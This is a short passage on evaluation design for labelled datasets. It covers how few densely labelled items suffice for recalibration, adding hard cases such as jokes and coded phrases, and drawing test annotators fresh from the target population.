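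Only a small part of a dataset needs dense test labels. Zhou and colleagues needed only ten to 100 densely labelled items to recalibrate their models, although they used more than 1,400 in each part to measure the results. A random selection of items shows how well the model does overall, and researchers can add items they expect to be difficult, such as jokes and coded phrases, and report those results separately. The test annotators should be new people from the target population, because a model that has learned the habits of six annotators will do well on any item those six have labelled, however densely.
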